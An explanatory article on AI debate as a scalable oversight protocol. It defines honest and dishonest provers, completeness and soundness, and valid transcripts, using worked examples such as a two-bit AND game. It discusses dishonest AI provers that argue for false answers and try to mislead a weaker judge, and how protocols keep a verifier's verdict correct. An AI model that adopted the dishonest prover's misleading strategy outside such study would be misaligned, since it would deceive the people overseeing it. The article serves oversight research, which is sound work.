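# Honest and dishonest provers in AI debate: valid transcripts and correct verdicts

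## What a debate between two provers is

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, often a human, decides which of them is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a training game in which one agent wins, the other loses, and the human's decision supplies the reward. Theorists have since developed the game within computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and communication a problem requires, where they can prove under what conditions the judge's decision is correct. Their proofs use "honest" and "dishonest" in a narrower sense than the ordinary one.

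Debate is meant to address a problem called scalable oversight. Training with human feedback relies on raters who can tell good outputs from bad, and this breaks down when outputs are too long or too hard to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Correctness depends on human judgement, but experts who read a whole contract carefully would produce only one training example. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent's instructions leave many choices open and some rules unstated, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup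 statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper and code directly.

Debate reduces how much a person has to judge. Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, proposes a move, an amateur cannot tell whether it is good. But two copies of the program can play the game out from there, and even a novice can count the score at the end. A full explanation of why the move is good would cover an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies, and the game follows only one path through it. That path is still evidence about the tree, because two strong players chose it while trying to beat each other.

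The same should hold for arguments. Suppose two AI systems dispute a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One says a lemma is the first mistake, and the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They keep narrowing the dispute until they disagree about one inference simple enough for the judge to check.

### The provers, the verifier and the question

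In the theory, the two AI systems are called provers or debaters, and the party that decides between them is called the verifier or judge. They debate a question with a yes-or-no answer. The input x is a string of bits that encodes the particular case, such as the text of one contract. A function f gives the correct answer, with f(x) = 1 for yes and f(x) = 0 for no. Many papers instead use a language L, the set of all inputs whose correct answer is yes, so "x is in L" means the same as "f(x) = 1". Considering only yes-or-no questions loses little generality, since standard techniques turn the task of finding a solution into a series of such questions.

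*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) names the provers after the answers they defend. Prover 0 tries to convince the verifier that f(x) = 0, and Prover 1 that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing messages for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and these messages make up the debate transcript. The verifier then consults the input and the transcript, perhaps only a few bits of them, and outputs 0 or 1. In principle, a message can be any string. If the provers are supposed to write something meaningful, such as the steps of a calculation, only the verifier's checks enforce this.

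This scheme has to include human judgement, which nobody can write down as a program. Theorists therefore represent it by an oracle, a black box that takes one encoded question and returns one bit, the answer a human would give, without showing how it was reached. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, give both the provers and the verifier access to the oracle. A prover's query represents an AI system predicting what a person would say from knowledge it acquired in training, while a verifier's query represents asking an actual person. Only the verifier's queries use human time, so a protocol can involve an enormous computation by the provers and still need little human time to supervise.

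### Honesty as a role

On every input one of the two answers is correct, so exactly one prover defends the correct answer. That prover is the honest prover, provided that it follows the strategy the protocol prescribes for it. Its opponent is the dishonest prover, which may send any messages. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) makes a similar distinction for a related model, in which an honest prover runs the specified algorithm and a malicious one may deviate from it. Neither definition depends on a prover's beliefs, motives or character.

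Suppose two provers debate whether a contract is free of errors, with Prover 1 always arguing yes and Prover 0 arguing no. Prover 1 has the honest role if the contract has no errors, but a single misplaced comma gives that role to Prover 0, even though the two AI systems are the same. A protocol must therefore prescribe a strategy for each prover to use on inputs where that prover is right. The verifier does not know which prover is right, since knowing that would already give it the answer.

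Under this convention, a dishonest prover may send only true messages, since "any messages at all" includes true ones. A prover can also argue for the correct answer without being honest in the technical sense. For example, it might overlook an error in its opponent's argument that the prescribed strategy would have found, in which case the theorems no longer apply to the debate.

In the original game, Irving and his co-authors let both debaters choose their answers, even the same answer. They counted this as an advantage because no agent then earns a reward specifically for defending a falsehood. For experiments, though, they assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest debater wins against every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would adopt it. This step from honesty as a role in a proof to honesty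 as a behaviour of a trained system depends on training that gets close to optimal play.

### Completeness and soundness

Completeness and soundness make a protocol trustworthy. Completeness means that when the correct answer is yes, the honest prover arguing yes beats every opponent with at least a stated probability. Soundness means that when the correct answer is no, a prover arguing yes beats an honest opponent with at most a stated probability. In the 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verifier outputs yes with probability above one half when the correct answer is yes, and below one half when it is no. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between these probabilities. If nothing in the protocol is random, the honest prover always wins.

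The terms come from proofs with a single prover, where soundness is a stronger property. In an interactive proof, one powerful prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness in this setting to mean that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect output, except with small probability. A simple case, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also uses, is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula with many variables. Finding such an assignment may take impossibly long, but the verifier can easily check one by substituting the values. If no satisfying assignment exists, every string the prover could send will fail the check, so the verifier doesn't need an honest prover to protect it from a cheating one.

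A debate guarantees a correct verdict only if at least one prover is honest. Kol and Raz (2014) compare this guarantee with the single-prover one in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. With one prover, however it behaves, the verifier outputs either the correct value or a symbol meaning that the prover broke the rules, up to a small error. A dishonest prover can therefore deprive the verifier of an answer. With two competing provers, the verifier gets the correct value, again up to a small error, provided that one of them follows the protocol. If neither does, the verifier may get a wrong answer with no warning.

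A person who questions one chatbot and then decides whether to believe it has neither guarantee by default. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) equates this situation with "consultancy", which researchers use as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, one model defends one answer, and a weaker judge can question the model but hears no opponent.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of debate is much older than its application to AI, and most of it concerns a class of problems called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, however long the computation takes. Finding perfect play in a game with a limited number of turns is one of them, because a program can search the exponentially large tree of possible games one branch at a time, reusing the same memory.

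Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), in *Alternation*, studied a theoretical machine that can split into several continuations at each step. At an "existential" step the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a "universal" step only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can decide in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial memory. The machine's computation can be read as a game in which a player arguing yes picks the continuation at existential steps and an opponent picks it at universal steps. The machine accepts exactly when the player arguing yes can force a win.

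Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz then introduced refereed games, in which two provers of unlimited power compete before an efficient verifier. These games already had the honesty convention. As Kol and Raz put it, the prover who is right follows the protocol and the other is untrusted. Gutoski and Watrous (2004) point out in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* that the messages between a prover and the verifier stay hidden from the other prover, whereas in AI debate everyone reads everything. This secrecy affects what the verifier can decide. Feige and Kilian (1997) showed that refereed games with a single round can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that games with polynomially many rounds can decide all of EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time.

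The word "debate" had entered the theory by then. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter who only has time to catch a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They proved that, with the right format, a verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE with high probability by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate.

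A more practical line of work came from cloud computing. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) let a weak client give the same computation to several servers and showed that the client gets the correct answer as long as one server is honest. They built a prototype, Quin, for Windows programs. According to Canetti and colleagues, one protocol from this line of work is now used commercially in an application where the provers compete and the protocol gives them an incentive to be truthful.

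Irving, Christiano and Amodei brought the idea to AI safety. To see what debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. If H answers a question q alone, it can handle only problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. If one debater may first send a message x, H can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as the satisfiability problem above. If an opponent may reply with y, the answer is yes when some x exists such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further message adds another "there is" or "for every", in alternation. When the number of messages may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. This means that every problem in that class has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.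 The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula, and the debaters take turns choosing values for its variables.

Their example of counting primes shows how such a weak judge can decide a debate. Alice, the prover who sets out the argument, states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. Subtracting gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob, the challenger, names that half, Alice splits it in the same way, and so on. If all of Alice's counts are true, Bob has no false count to point to. A range of 2^100 numbers shrinks to a single number after 100 halvings, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge does only some addition and subtraction and one primality test.

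The three authors called these results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also reported a small experiment in which two debaters argued over which handwritten digit an MNIST image showed. The debaters took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, six in all. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, while the classifier was 59.4% accurate when given six random pixels.

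### Why a second prover

Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can also decide every problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover, with no honest opponent. This seems to make the second prover unnecessary.

The case for a second prover rests on computations that consult an oracle, or black box. Shamir's theorem concerns computations with an explicit mathematical definition and fails for those that consult an oracle. The 2018 result still holds when any oracle is added, a property that theorists call relativization. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain the difficulty for a single prover in *How to Avoid Debate*. Suppose a computation consults the oracle many times and its output changes if any one of the answers is wrong. A verifier facing one untrusted prover would have to check every answer, which is the work it was trying to avoid. If there is also an honest opponent,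 the opponent can point to the false answer, and the verifier needs only one query to check it. Similarly, if a contract's validity depends on every clause, a judge could read the one sentence an honest opponent points to instead of the whole contract.

Chen and colleagues note that debate relies on the assumptions that the two models have the right incentives, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption especially worrying, and their own protocols avoid it for some restricted kinds of computation. Irving and colleagues had already acknowledged that their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they treated whether this is true in any particular setting as a question for experiment.

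## The rules of the game and what each prover must be able to force

For one honest prover to be enough for a correct decision, the rules must specify who writes what, how much the verifier reads and what each prover must be able to achieve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define a particularly minimal set of rules, called a (k, ℓ)-debate, which leaves out chance, human judgement and any limit on the provers' computing power.

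### The (k, ℓ)-debate

The debate concerns a fixed function f that takes n bits and returns one bit. Both provers and the verifier know the rule for computing f, but the verifier may read too little of the input x to apply it. Prover 0 writes a bit α₁, Prover 1 replies with a bit β₁, Prover 0 writes α₂, and so on until each has written k bits. The protocol sets k in advance, so k cannot depend on x. A longer message, such as a page number, takes several rounds, and the verifier can ignore the other prover's bits in between.

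The verifier then has n + 2k bits available, the input and the debate transcript, and may read ℓ of them. It reads them one at a time and can choose which bit to read next based on those it has already read. It uses no randomness, so the same input and transcript always produce the same verdict. V(x, α, β) denotes that verdict, where α is all of Prover 0's bits and β is all of Prover 1's.

These rules make a debate for f if two conditions hold. The first covers inputs whose correct answer is yes. For every x with f(x) = 1,

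∀α₁ ∃β₁ ∀α₂ ∃β₂ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ : V(x, α, β) = 1.

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". In words: whatever Prover 0 writes first, Prover 1 has a reply such that, whatever Prover 0 writes next, Prover 1 again has a reply, and so on through round k, after which the verifier outputs 1. The second condition covers inputs whose correct answer is no. For every x with f(x) = 0,

∃α₁ ∀β₁ ∃α₂ ∀β₂ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ : V(x, α, β) = 0.

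Here Prover 0 sends the first bit and can choose each of its bits, based on Prover 1's replies so far, so that the verifier outputs 0 whatever Prover 1 sends.

In both lines, ∃ quantifies the honest prover's bits and ∀ quantifies its opponent's. The honest prover needs one good bit at each turn, but it has to be ready for either bit from its opponent. The order of the symbols also matters. Prover 1 chooses β₁ after seeing α₁ but before seeing α₂, so β₁ can depend on α₁ but not on α₂. A strategy is a rule that gives a prover's next bit for every possible run of earlier bits. A prover can force a win if it has a strategy that wins against everything its opponent could write.

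Prover 0 goes first only by convention. In the 2018 version by Irving and colleagues, the debater arguing yes went first. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, switching who starts changes the number of bits the best verifier has to read by at most one.

### The smallest case: two bits

Let f be the AND of two bits, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, a contract with two clauses might be valid only if both clauses are sound. Prover 0, arguing that the answer is 0, claims that one of the two bits is 0, writing α₁ = 0 to name the first bit or α₁ = 1 to name the second. The rules then give Prover 1 a turn to write a bit, which the verifier ignores. The verifier reads α₁, reads the input bit that Prover 0 named, and outputs that bit's value. This is a debate with k = 1 and ℓ = 2.

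| Input x₁x₂ | Correct answer | Verdict if Prover 0 names x₁ | Verdict if Prover 0 names x₂ | Who can force a win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Prover 0, by naming either bit |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Prover 0, by naming x₁ |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Prover 0, by naming x₂ |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prover 1, whatever it writes |

Each of the first three inputs contains a 0, and an honest Prover 0 points to one. The input 11 contains no 0, so every choice Prover 0 makes leads the verifier to a 1. Both conditions hold, so this is a debate for AND.

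Logicians knew this game long before anyone proposed it for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes how Jaakko Hintikka explained the truth of a sentence through a contest between two players, ∀ and ∃. Player ∀ wins if the sentence is false. If the sentence is "P and Q", ∀ picks which part they examine next, and if it is "P or Q", ∃ picks. Prover 0 plays the role of ∀ here, and if f were the OR of two bits, Prover 1 would name a bit instead.

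With a two-bit input, the verifier reads two bits whether it judges the debate or reads x₁ and x₂ directly. Debate requires less reading on longer inputs. For the AND of 1,024 bits, Prover 0 needs ten bits to name a position, and the verifier reads those ten bits and one bit of the input.

The example also shows why both provers have to know x. If Prover 0 had to choose a bit without seeing the input, it would lose on 10 if it always named x₁ and on 01 if it always named x₂. One sentence in the 2026 paper reverses this, stating that the verifier knows x and the provers do not. This must be a slip, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues go on to write that both provers see x, and their two conditions let each prover's bits depend on it. The verifier can also read x, but only by using some of its ℓ queries.

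### Exactly one prover can force a win

Nothing in the rules says outright that the two provers cannot both be stuck, each able to spoil the other's plans and neither able to win for certain. Negating the first condition rules this out. Take any input x and suppose that Prover 1 cannot force a win, so that

∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ : V(x, α, β) = 1

is false. If it is false that every α₁ has a good reply, then some α₁ has no good reply. If no β₁ is a good reply, then every β₁ fails. So each ∀ becomes ∃ and each ∃ becomes ∀ as the "not" moves to the right, until it reaches the verdict. There "not 1" can only mean 0, because the verifier has no third output. The result is

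∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ : V(x, α, β) = 0,

which is the statement that Prover 0 can force a win. The two provers cannot both have winning strategies either, since playing the strategies against each other would produce a single transcript with two different verdicts.

This is a special case of a general fact about games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zermelo knew in 1913 that in every game of this kind with a bounded number of moves and no draws, one player has a winning strategy. The argument doesn't use any property of f, and it works for any verifier, even a badly designed one.

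Suppose the verifier reads only Prover 1's last bit and outputs it. Prover 1 can then force a win on every input by ending with a 1. This is a valid debate, but for the function that always equals 1. Every verifier defines a function that equals 1 on exactly those inputs where Prover 1 can force a win, and the debate is for f only if that function is f. One prover can therefore always force a win, whatever the verifier checks, and the protocol designer must choose the checks so that the prover who can do so is the one with the correct answer. A human judge with a consistent bias would also define a function, though perhaps not the intended one.

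### The verifier's function and the function under debate

V and f both output 0 or 1, but f takes only the input, whereas V also takes the transcript, so a bad transcript can make V(x, α, β) differ from f(x). The two-bit example has eight combinations of an input and a choice by Prover 0. The verdict is wrong in two of them, when Prover 0 names x₂ on input 01 and when it names x₁ on input 10. In both cases Prover 0 had the correct answer but failed to play its prescribed strategy.

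Even so, V determines f completely. A statement about "every bit α₁" is the AND of two statements, one with α₁ = 0 and one with α₁ = 1, and a statement about "some bit β₁" is the OR of two. For the two-bit game this gives

f(x) = V(x, α₁ = 0) AND V(x, α₁ = 1) = x₁ AND x₂,

leaving out Prover 1's bit, which has no effect. The same expansion works for any number of rounds, although each further bit of the transcript doubles the number of copies of V. A debate of ten rounds has twenty bits and needs about a million copies. This is how a verifier with a very simple V can settle a question it could never have worked out alone: f is V combined over all possible debates, and the verifier looks at one.

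The expansion also shows that if f depends on some bit of the input, V must depend on it too, because otherwise the bit could not affect the formula's value. The verifier need not read that bit in every debate, but it must do so for at least one transcript.

### What changes when moves are hidden

The proof that one prover can force a win assumes that the provers take turns and see each other's moves. In a game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player picks 0 or 1, and one wins if the numbers match while the other wins if they differ. In the debate version, the verifier outputs 1 when α₁ = β₁. If Prover 0 writes first and Prover 1 sees the bit, Prover 1 can copy it and win. If neither prover sees the other's bit before choosing, neither has a winning strategy.

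In the hidden version, every choice by one player can be beaten, but no single choice beats both 0 and 1. So "for every strategy of the opponent there is one that defeats it" is a weaker statement than "there is a strategy that defeats every opponent". The two are equivalent in an open game between unlimited players, and Condon and colleagues use this in their 1995 definition of a debate. For inputs with the answer no, they first require that every strategy of the player arguing yes can lead to some debate in which the verifier is unlikely to accept. They then give what they describe as an equivalent requirement, that the player arguing no has one strategy that works against every strategy of the player arguing yes.

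The difference matters again when the provers have limited computing power, because each cheating strategy might have a quick refutation without there being one quick method that refutes them all. Li and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their protocol from an earlier one, prover-estimator debate. In their protocol, the honest side wins by following one prescribed strategy, whatever the opponent does, with certainty or with overwhelming probability depending on the side. The earlier protocol guarantees only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. They consider this guarantee technically much weaker, and less stable and tractable as a training target. Irving and colleagues noted a related difficulty in 2018: agents with limited capacity may play a game in which everything is visible as though part of it were hidden.

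### Time limits and a chance of error

Unlimited provers who never make mistakes are a poor model of two language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define a debate protocol that allows for randomness and limited computing time. It consists of three programs (A, B, V), formally Turing machines with access to the human-judgement oracle. A argues that the answer is yes and B that it is no, so A corresponds to Prover 1 and B to Prover 0. V is the verifier. Messages may be longer than one bit.

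Three quantities measure the resources a protocol uses: the honest provers' running time P_time, the verifier's running time V_time, and the number q of queries the verifier makes to the oracle. Each query is a question to a human judge, so q differs from ℓ in the 2026 paper, which counts the bits of input and transcript that the verifier reads.

Two further numbers set the reliability, with 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0. The protocol decides a language L with completeness c and soundness s if:

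- *Completeness:* when x is in L, then for every program B′ the debate between A and B′ ends with V outputting 1 with probability at least c.
- *Soundness:* when x is not in L, then for every program A′ the debate between A′ and B ends with V outputting 1 with probability at most s.

A and B are the prescribed programs, which the protocol's designer has to supply, while A′ and B′ are arbitrary opponents with no limit on their running time, so the time limit binds only the honest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the wish that telling the truth should be easier than lying. Earlier definitions also let the honest prover compute without limit. In the 2024 conference version, they object that such a definition would admit protocols in which an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible solution. They reserve the name "doubly-efficient"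 for protocols in which P_time grows polynomially with the input and the verifier does far less work than that.

The soundness clause limits how often A′ can win, and so guarantees that the honest B wins more than half the time when B is right. V outputs either 0 or 1, so if it outputs 1 with probability at most s, it outputs 0 with probability at least 1 − s, which is more than one half. Completeness gives A the same guarantee when A is right.

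The two-bit game, in which A does nothing and B names a bit, shows how much depends on B. With the prescribed B, the game has c = 1 and s = 0. If we replace B with a program that always names x₂, the verifier wrongly outputs 1 on input 01, even though A has not lied.

When c = 1, s = 0 and the provers take turns, the 2023 clauses amount to the two conditions of the (k, ℓ)-debate with time limits added. With smaller c and larger s, the honest prover can lose by chance. One of the 2023 protocols, for human judgement that varies from person to person, has c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. That margin is small for a single debate, but a prover who wins each with probability 3/5 wins most of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

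The newer, simpler definition is tidier in one respect, because the 2023 definition allows verifiers that decide no language. Under the 2023 definition, both provers send a message in every round, and each sees only the messages of earlier rounds. They can take turns by sending empty messages, but they can also move simultaneously. A verifier might, for example, check whether two simultaneous bits match. However A picks its bit, even at random, some B′ can hold the probability of a match to one half or less, and however B picks, some A′ can raise it to one half or more. Neither prover can guarantee winning with probability above one half, but the definition requires the honest prover to do so, so this verifier decides no language. A designer using the 2023 definition therefore has to prove that the verifier decides some language, as well as that it decides the right one.

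### One zero-sum game for each input

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also restate their 2023 definition in terms of game theory. For a verifier V and an input x, they define a two-player game G(V, x). The first player chooses any program A and the second any program B. The first player's payoff is the probability that V outputs 1, and the second player's is one minus that probability. The payoffs always add up to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Subtracting one half from each makes them add up to zero, as the term "zero-sum" requires, without changing what either player should do.

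A debate protocol decides L if two conditions hold across all of these games. If x is in L, the first player has a strategy, computable in time P_time, that earns at least c against every opponent. If x is not in L, the second player has one that earns at least 1 − s. In both cases, the prover with the correct answer can secure more than half the total payoff. In the two-bit game on input 01, B earns 1 by naming x₁ and 0 by naming x₂. On 11, B earns 0 whichever bit it names. The payoff therefore gives a prover on the wrong side of a perfectly reliable game no reason to prefer one message to another.

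Each x has its own game, and the guarantee holds for every x. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead defines one game over a distribution of questions, in which each player commits to a strategy for all of them. A protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. This is closer to how developers train a model, with one set of weights for many questions, but the guarantee for any particular contract or research paper is weaker.

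The strength of the incentive for honesty also depends on c. If c = 1, the prescribed strategy always wins, so no alternative can do better against any opponent, and game theorists call it dominant. If c = 3/5, the strategy wins with probability 3/5 against the strongest opponent, but a trick might win more often against an opponent that falls for it. Whether a model in training would learn the prescribed strategy or the trick depends on the opponents it meets.

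## When a transcript is valid for an input and for a function

A protocol's guarantee covers only debates in which the prover with the correct answer plays its prescribed strategy. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "valid transcript" for any record that such a debate can produce. "Valid" doesn't have its usual meaning in logic here, where an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises.

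### The definitions

A debate system consists of a strategy for Prover 0, a strategy for Prover 1 and a verifier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define three terms:

- A debate system is valid for f on input x if it correctly outputs f(x).
- A debate transcript is valid for f on input x if it can arise on x when an honest prover debates an opponent that may or may not be honest.
- A debate transcript is valid for f if it is valid for f on at least one input.

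Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a system valid if it meets the two conditions of a (k, ℓ)-debate. It is not enough that the two prescribed strategies lead to f(x) when played against each other. For example, suppose a verifier for the AND of two bits outputs Prover 0's bit, and Prover 0's prescribed strategy is to write the correct answer. The output is right on every input if Prover 0 follows that strategy, but on 11 a dishonest Prover 0 could write 0 and win, so the system fails the conditions.

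The strategies are part of the system, so a transcript is valid only relative to them. Often several strategies would win, and the designer picks one, as Li and colleagues do in a proof about their 2026 protocol. In that protocol, a prover called Alice answers a question and supports her answer with sub-claims. The honest Alice gives the correct answer, breaks it into sub-claims exactly as one particular tree specifies, and answers each of them correctly. Another tree might work just as well, but using it would be a different strategy.

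*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* represents each message as a function of the input and earlier messages. When the strategies are deterministic, we can test whether a transcript is valid on x by checking only the messages from the prover whose answer is f(x). The transcript is valid if each of these messages matches what that prover's prescribed strategy outputs given x and the earlier messages.

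Validity doesn't depend on how the prover came to write its messages. If a prover tosses coins and happens to write the prescribed bits, the transcript is still valid. The verifier can't check validity, because that requires knowing which prover is right. Validity is a tool for reasoning about a protocol, and no one checks it during a debate.

### Validity in the two-bit game

In the two-bit game, the verifier outputs the value of the bit that Prover 0 claims is 0. On 00, Prover 0 wins by naming either bit, so the designer has to pick one, say x₁. Prover 1 has the honest role only on 11, where what it writes doesn't affect the output, but its strategy still has to specify a bit, say 0. The table lists the debates in which Prover 1 writes 0.

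| Input x₁x₂ | Prover 0's claim | Is the claim true? | Is the transcript valid on this input? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | x₁ is 0 | Yes | Yes | 0, correct |
| 00 | x₂ is 0 | Yes | No | 0, correct |
| 01 | x₁ is 0 | Yes | Yes | 0, correct |
| 01 | x₂ is 0 | No | No | 1, wrong |
| 10 | x₁ is 0 | No | No | 1, wrong |
| 10 | x₂ is 0 | Yes | Yes | 0, correct |
| 11 | x₁ is 0 | No | Yes | 1, correct |
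| 11 | x₂ is 0 | No | Yes | 1, correct |

On input 10, the claim "x₂ is 0" is true, and an honest Prover 0 makes it. On input 11, the claim is false and the Prover 0 who makes it is dishonest, but the transcript is still valid because Prover 1 has followed its own strategy. The same transcript is therefore valid on two inputs with different correct answers, and nobody could tell from the transcript alone which answer is right. The verifier gets both cases right because it also looks up x₂.

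The two wrong verdicts in the table don't violate the protocol's guarantee, because neither transcript is valid on its input. On input 00, the transcript claiming "x₂ is 0" is true and leads to the correct verdict. It is invalid only because the designer chose x₁. If the designer had chosen x₂, this transcript would be valid instead of the one naming x₁.

Containing only true claims is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a transcript to be valid. If Prover 1 writes 1 instead of 0 on 11, the transcript is not valid because Prover 1 has departed from its strategy, even though nobody reads that bit and the verdict stays the same.

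Validity for f is a much weaker property than validity on a particular input. When Prover 1 writes 0, the transcript that names x₁ is valid on 00, 01 and 11, so it is valid for f. But the verifier errs when that transcript arises on 10. The verdict is reliable only if the transcript is valid on the input under debate.

### Counting the valid transcripts

Condon and colleagues picture all possible debates as a tree. Each point in the debate has one branch for a 0 and one for a 1, and each path from the root to the end is one complete debate. A prover's strategy is a smaller tree inside this one, which keeps only the branch the prover would choose at the prover's turns and both branches at the opponent's turns. The valid transcripts on x are the paths from the root to the end of the honest prover's smaller tree.

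In a (k, ℓ)-debate the provers write 2k bits, so there are 4^k possible transcripts. Once the honest prover's strategy is fixed, only the opponent's k bits are free, so each input has 2^k valid transcripts. A ten-round debate has 1,048,576 possible transcripts, of which 1,024 are valid on any given input. Several valid transcripts may support the same verdict, so a correct verdict does not determine what else a transcript conveys.

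A designer may also give each prover a program that runs on every input, including those where the prover is wrong, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do in their 2023 definition. The two programs together produce exactly one transcript, so both provers follow their programs in only one of the 1,024 valid transcripts. In the other 1,023, only the prover with the correct answer follows its program. In the 1,047,552 invalid transcripts, that prover departs from its program, and the protocol guarantees nothing about the verdict, whether or not the other prover follows its own.

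Some transcripts are not valid on any input. There are 2^n inputs of n bits, so at most 2^n × 2^k transcripts are valid for f, which is fewer than the total of 4^k if k is greater than n. Such transcripts can also exist in shorter debates. For example, suppose the two-bit game has a second round in which the verifier ignores both bits and both provers should write 0. If Prover 1 writes 1 in the first round and Prover 0 writes 1 in the second, the transcript can't be valid on 00, 01 or 10, because Prover 0 has departed from its strategy, and it can't be valid on 11, because Prover 1 has departed from its own.

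### Correct verdicts from transcripts that are not valid

In a protocol without chance, validity on x guarantees a correct verdict, because the honest prover's strategy wins every debate it can lead to. But a transcript can have a correct verdict without being valid, as happens on input 00 in the two-bit game, because Prover 0 had another move that was just as good.

A verdict can also be correct because the opponent failed to exploit a mistake. In a variant of the two-bit game, Prover 1's bit matters when Prover 0 names x₂. Prover 1 writes 1 to object that x₁ is also 0. The verifier then reads x₁ and outputs 1 if the objection is true. In all other cases, it outputs the value of the named bit as before. This is still a debate for AND, but on 00 Prover 0 now has to name x₁. If it names x₂, Prover 1 can truthfully object and make the verifier output 1, which is incorrect. If Prover 1 doesn't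 object, the verifier still outputs the correct 0, even though Prover 0 made a losing move.

With the added rule, only one move on 00 is safe. Some proofs with a single prover have a similar property by design. In *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) study protocols in which, when the statement is true, only one answer to each of the verifier's messages leaves the prover a non-negligible chance of success. This uniqueness helps them prove many statements together with much less communication than proving each separately. Debate doesn't require this uniqueness, which isn't obviously desirable in a protocol meant to give correct verdicts. In the modified game, it makes a previously harmless departure from the strategy dangerous.

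Chance weakens the guarantee in the other direction, because it can make an honest prover lose. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the honest challenger, Bob, picks one of Alice's sub-claims at random to examine more closely. If he picks a true one, Alice may win even though her main claim is false. The transcript is then valid, because Bob has followed his strategy, but the verdict is wrong.

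In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use validity to define the error of a verifier that chooses at random which bits to read. The verifier must be right with probability at least 2/3, but only on transcripts that are valid for the given input. This makes its task a promise problem, in which an algorithm may assume that its input belongs to a certain set, and its output on other inputs doesn't matter. Here the promise is that the prover with the correct answer played honestly.

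### One transcript for two inputs

The two-bit game has a transcript that is valid on both 10 and 11. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to construct such a transcript in any (k, ℓ)-debate. Let w and w̃ be inputs that differ in one bit, with f(w) = 0 and f(w̃) = 1. For example, w might be a contract with one misplaced comma and w̃ the same contract with the comma corrected, where f equals 1 if the contract is free of errors and 0 otherwise. Prover 0 is the honest prover on w, and Prover 1 is the honest prover on w̃.

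The construction alternates between the two honest strategies:

1. Let α₁ be the bit that the honest Prover 0 writes first on w.
2. Let β₁ be the bit with which the honest Prover 1 replies to α₁ on w̃.
3. Let α₂ be the bit that the honest Prover 0 writes next on w, having seen α₁ and β₁.
4. Let β₂ be the honest Prover 1's reply on w̃ to everything so far, and continue in this way through round k.

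The resulting transcript is valid on both w and w̃, because it could come from a debate about either. In the debate about w, Prover 0 follows its strategy and a dishonest Prover 1 behaves as if the comma were correct. In the debate about w̃, Prover 1 follows its strategy and a dishonest Prover 0 argues exactly as it would if the comma were misplaced. Both debates are allowed because a dishonest prover may send anything, including what it would honestly have said about a slightly different contract.

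For the inputs 10 and 11, Prover 0 names x₂, the only 0 in 10, in step 1, and Prover 1 writes its prescribed 0 in step 2. This is the transcript from the table that is valid on both inputs.

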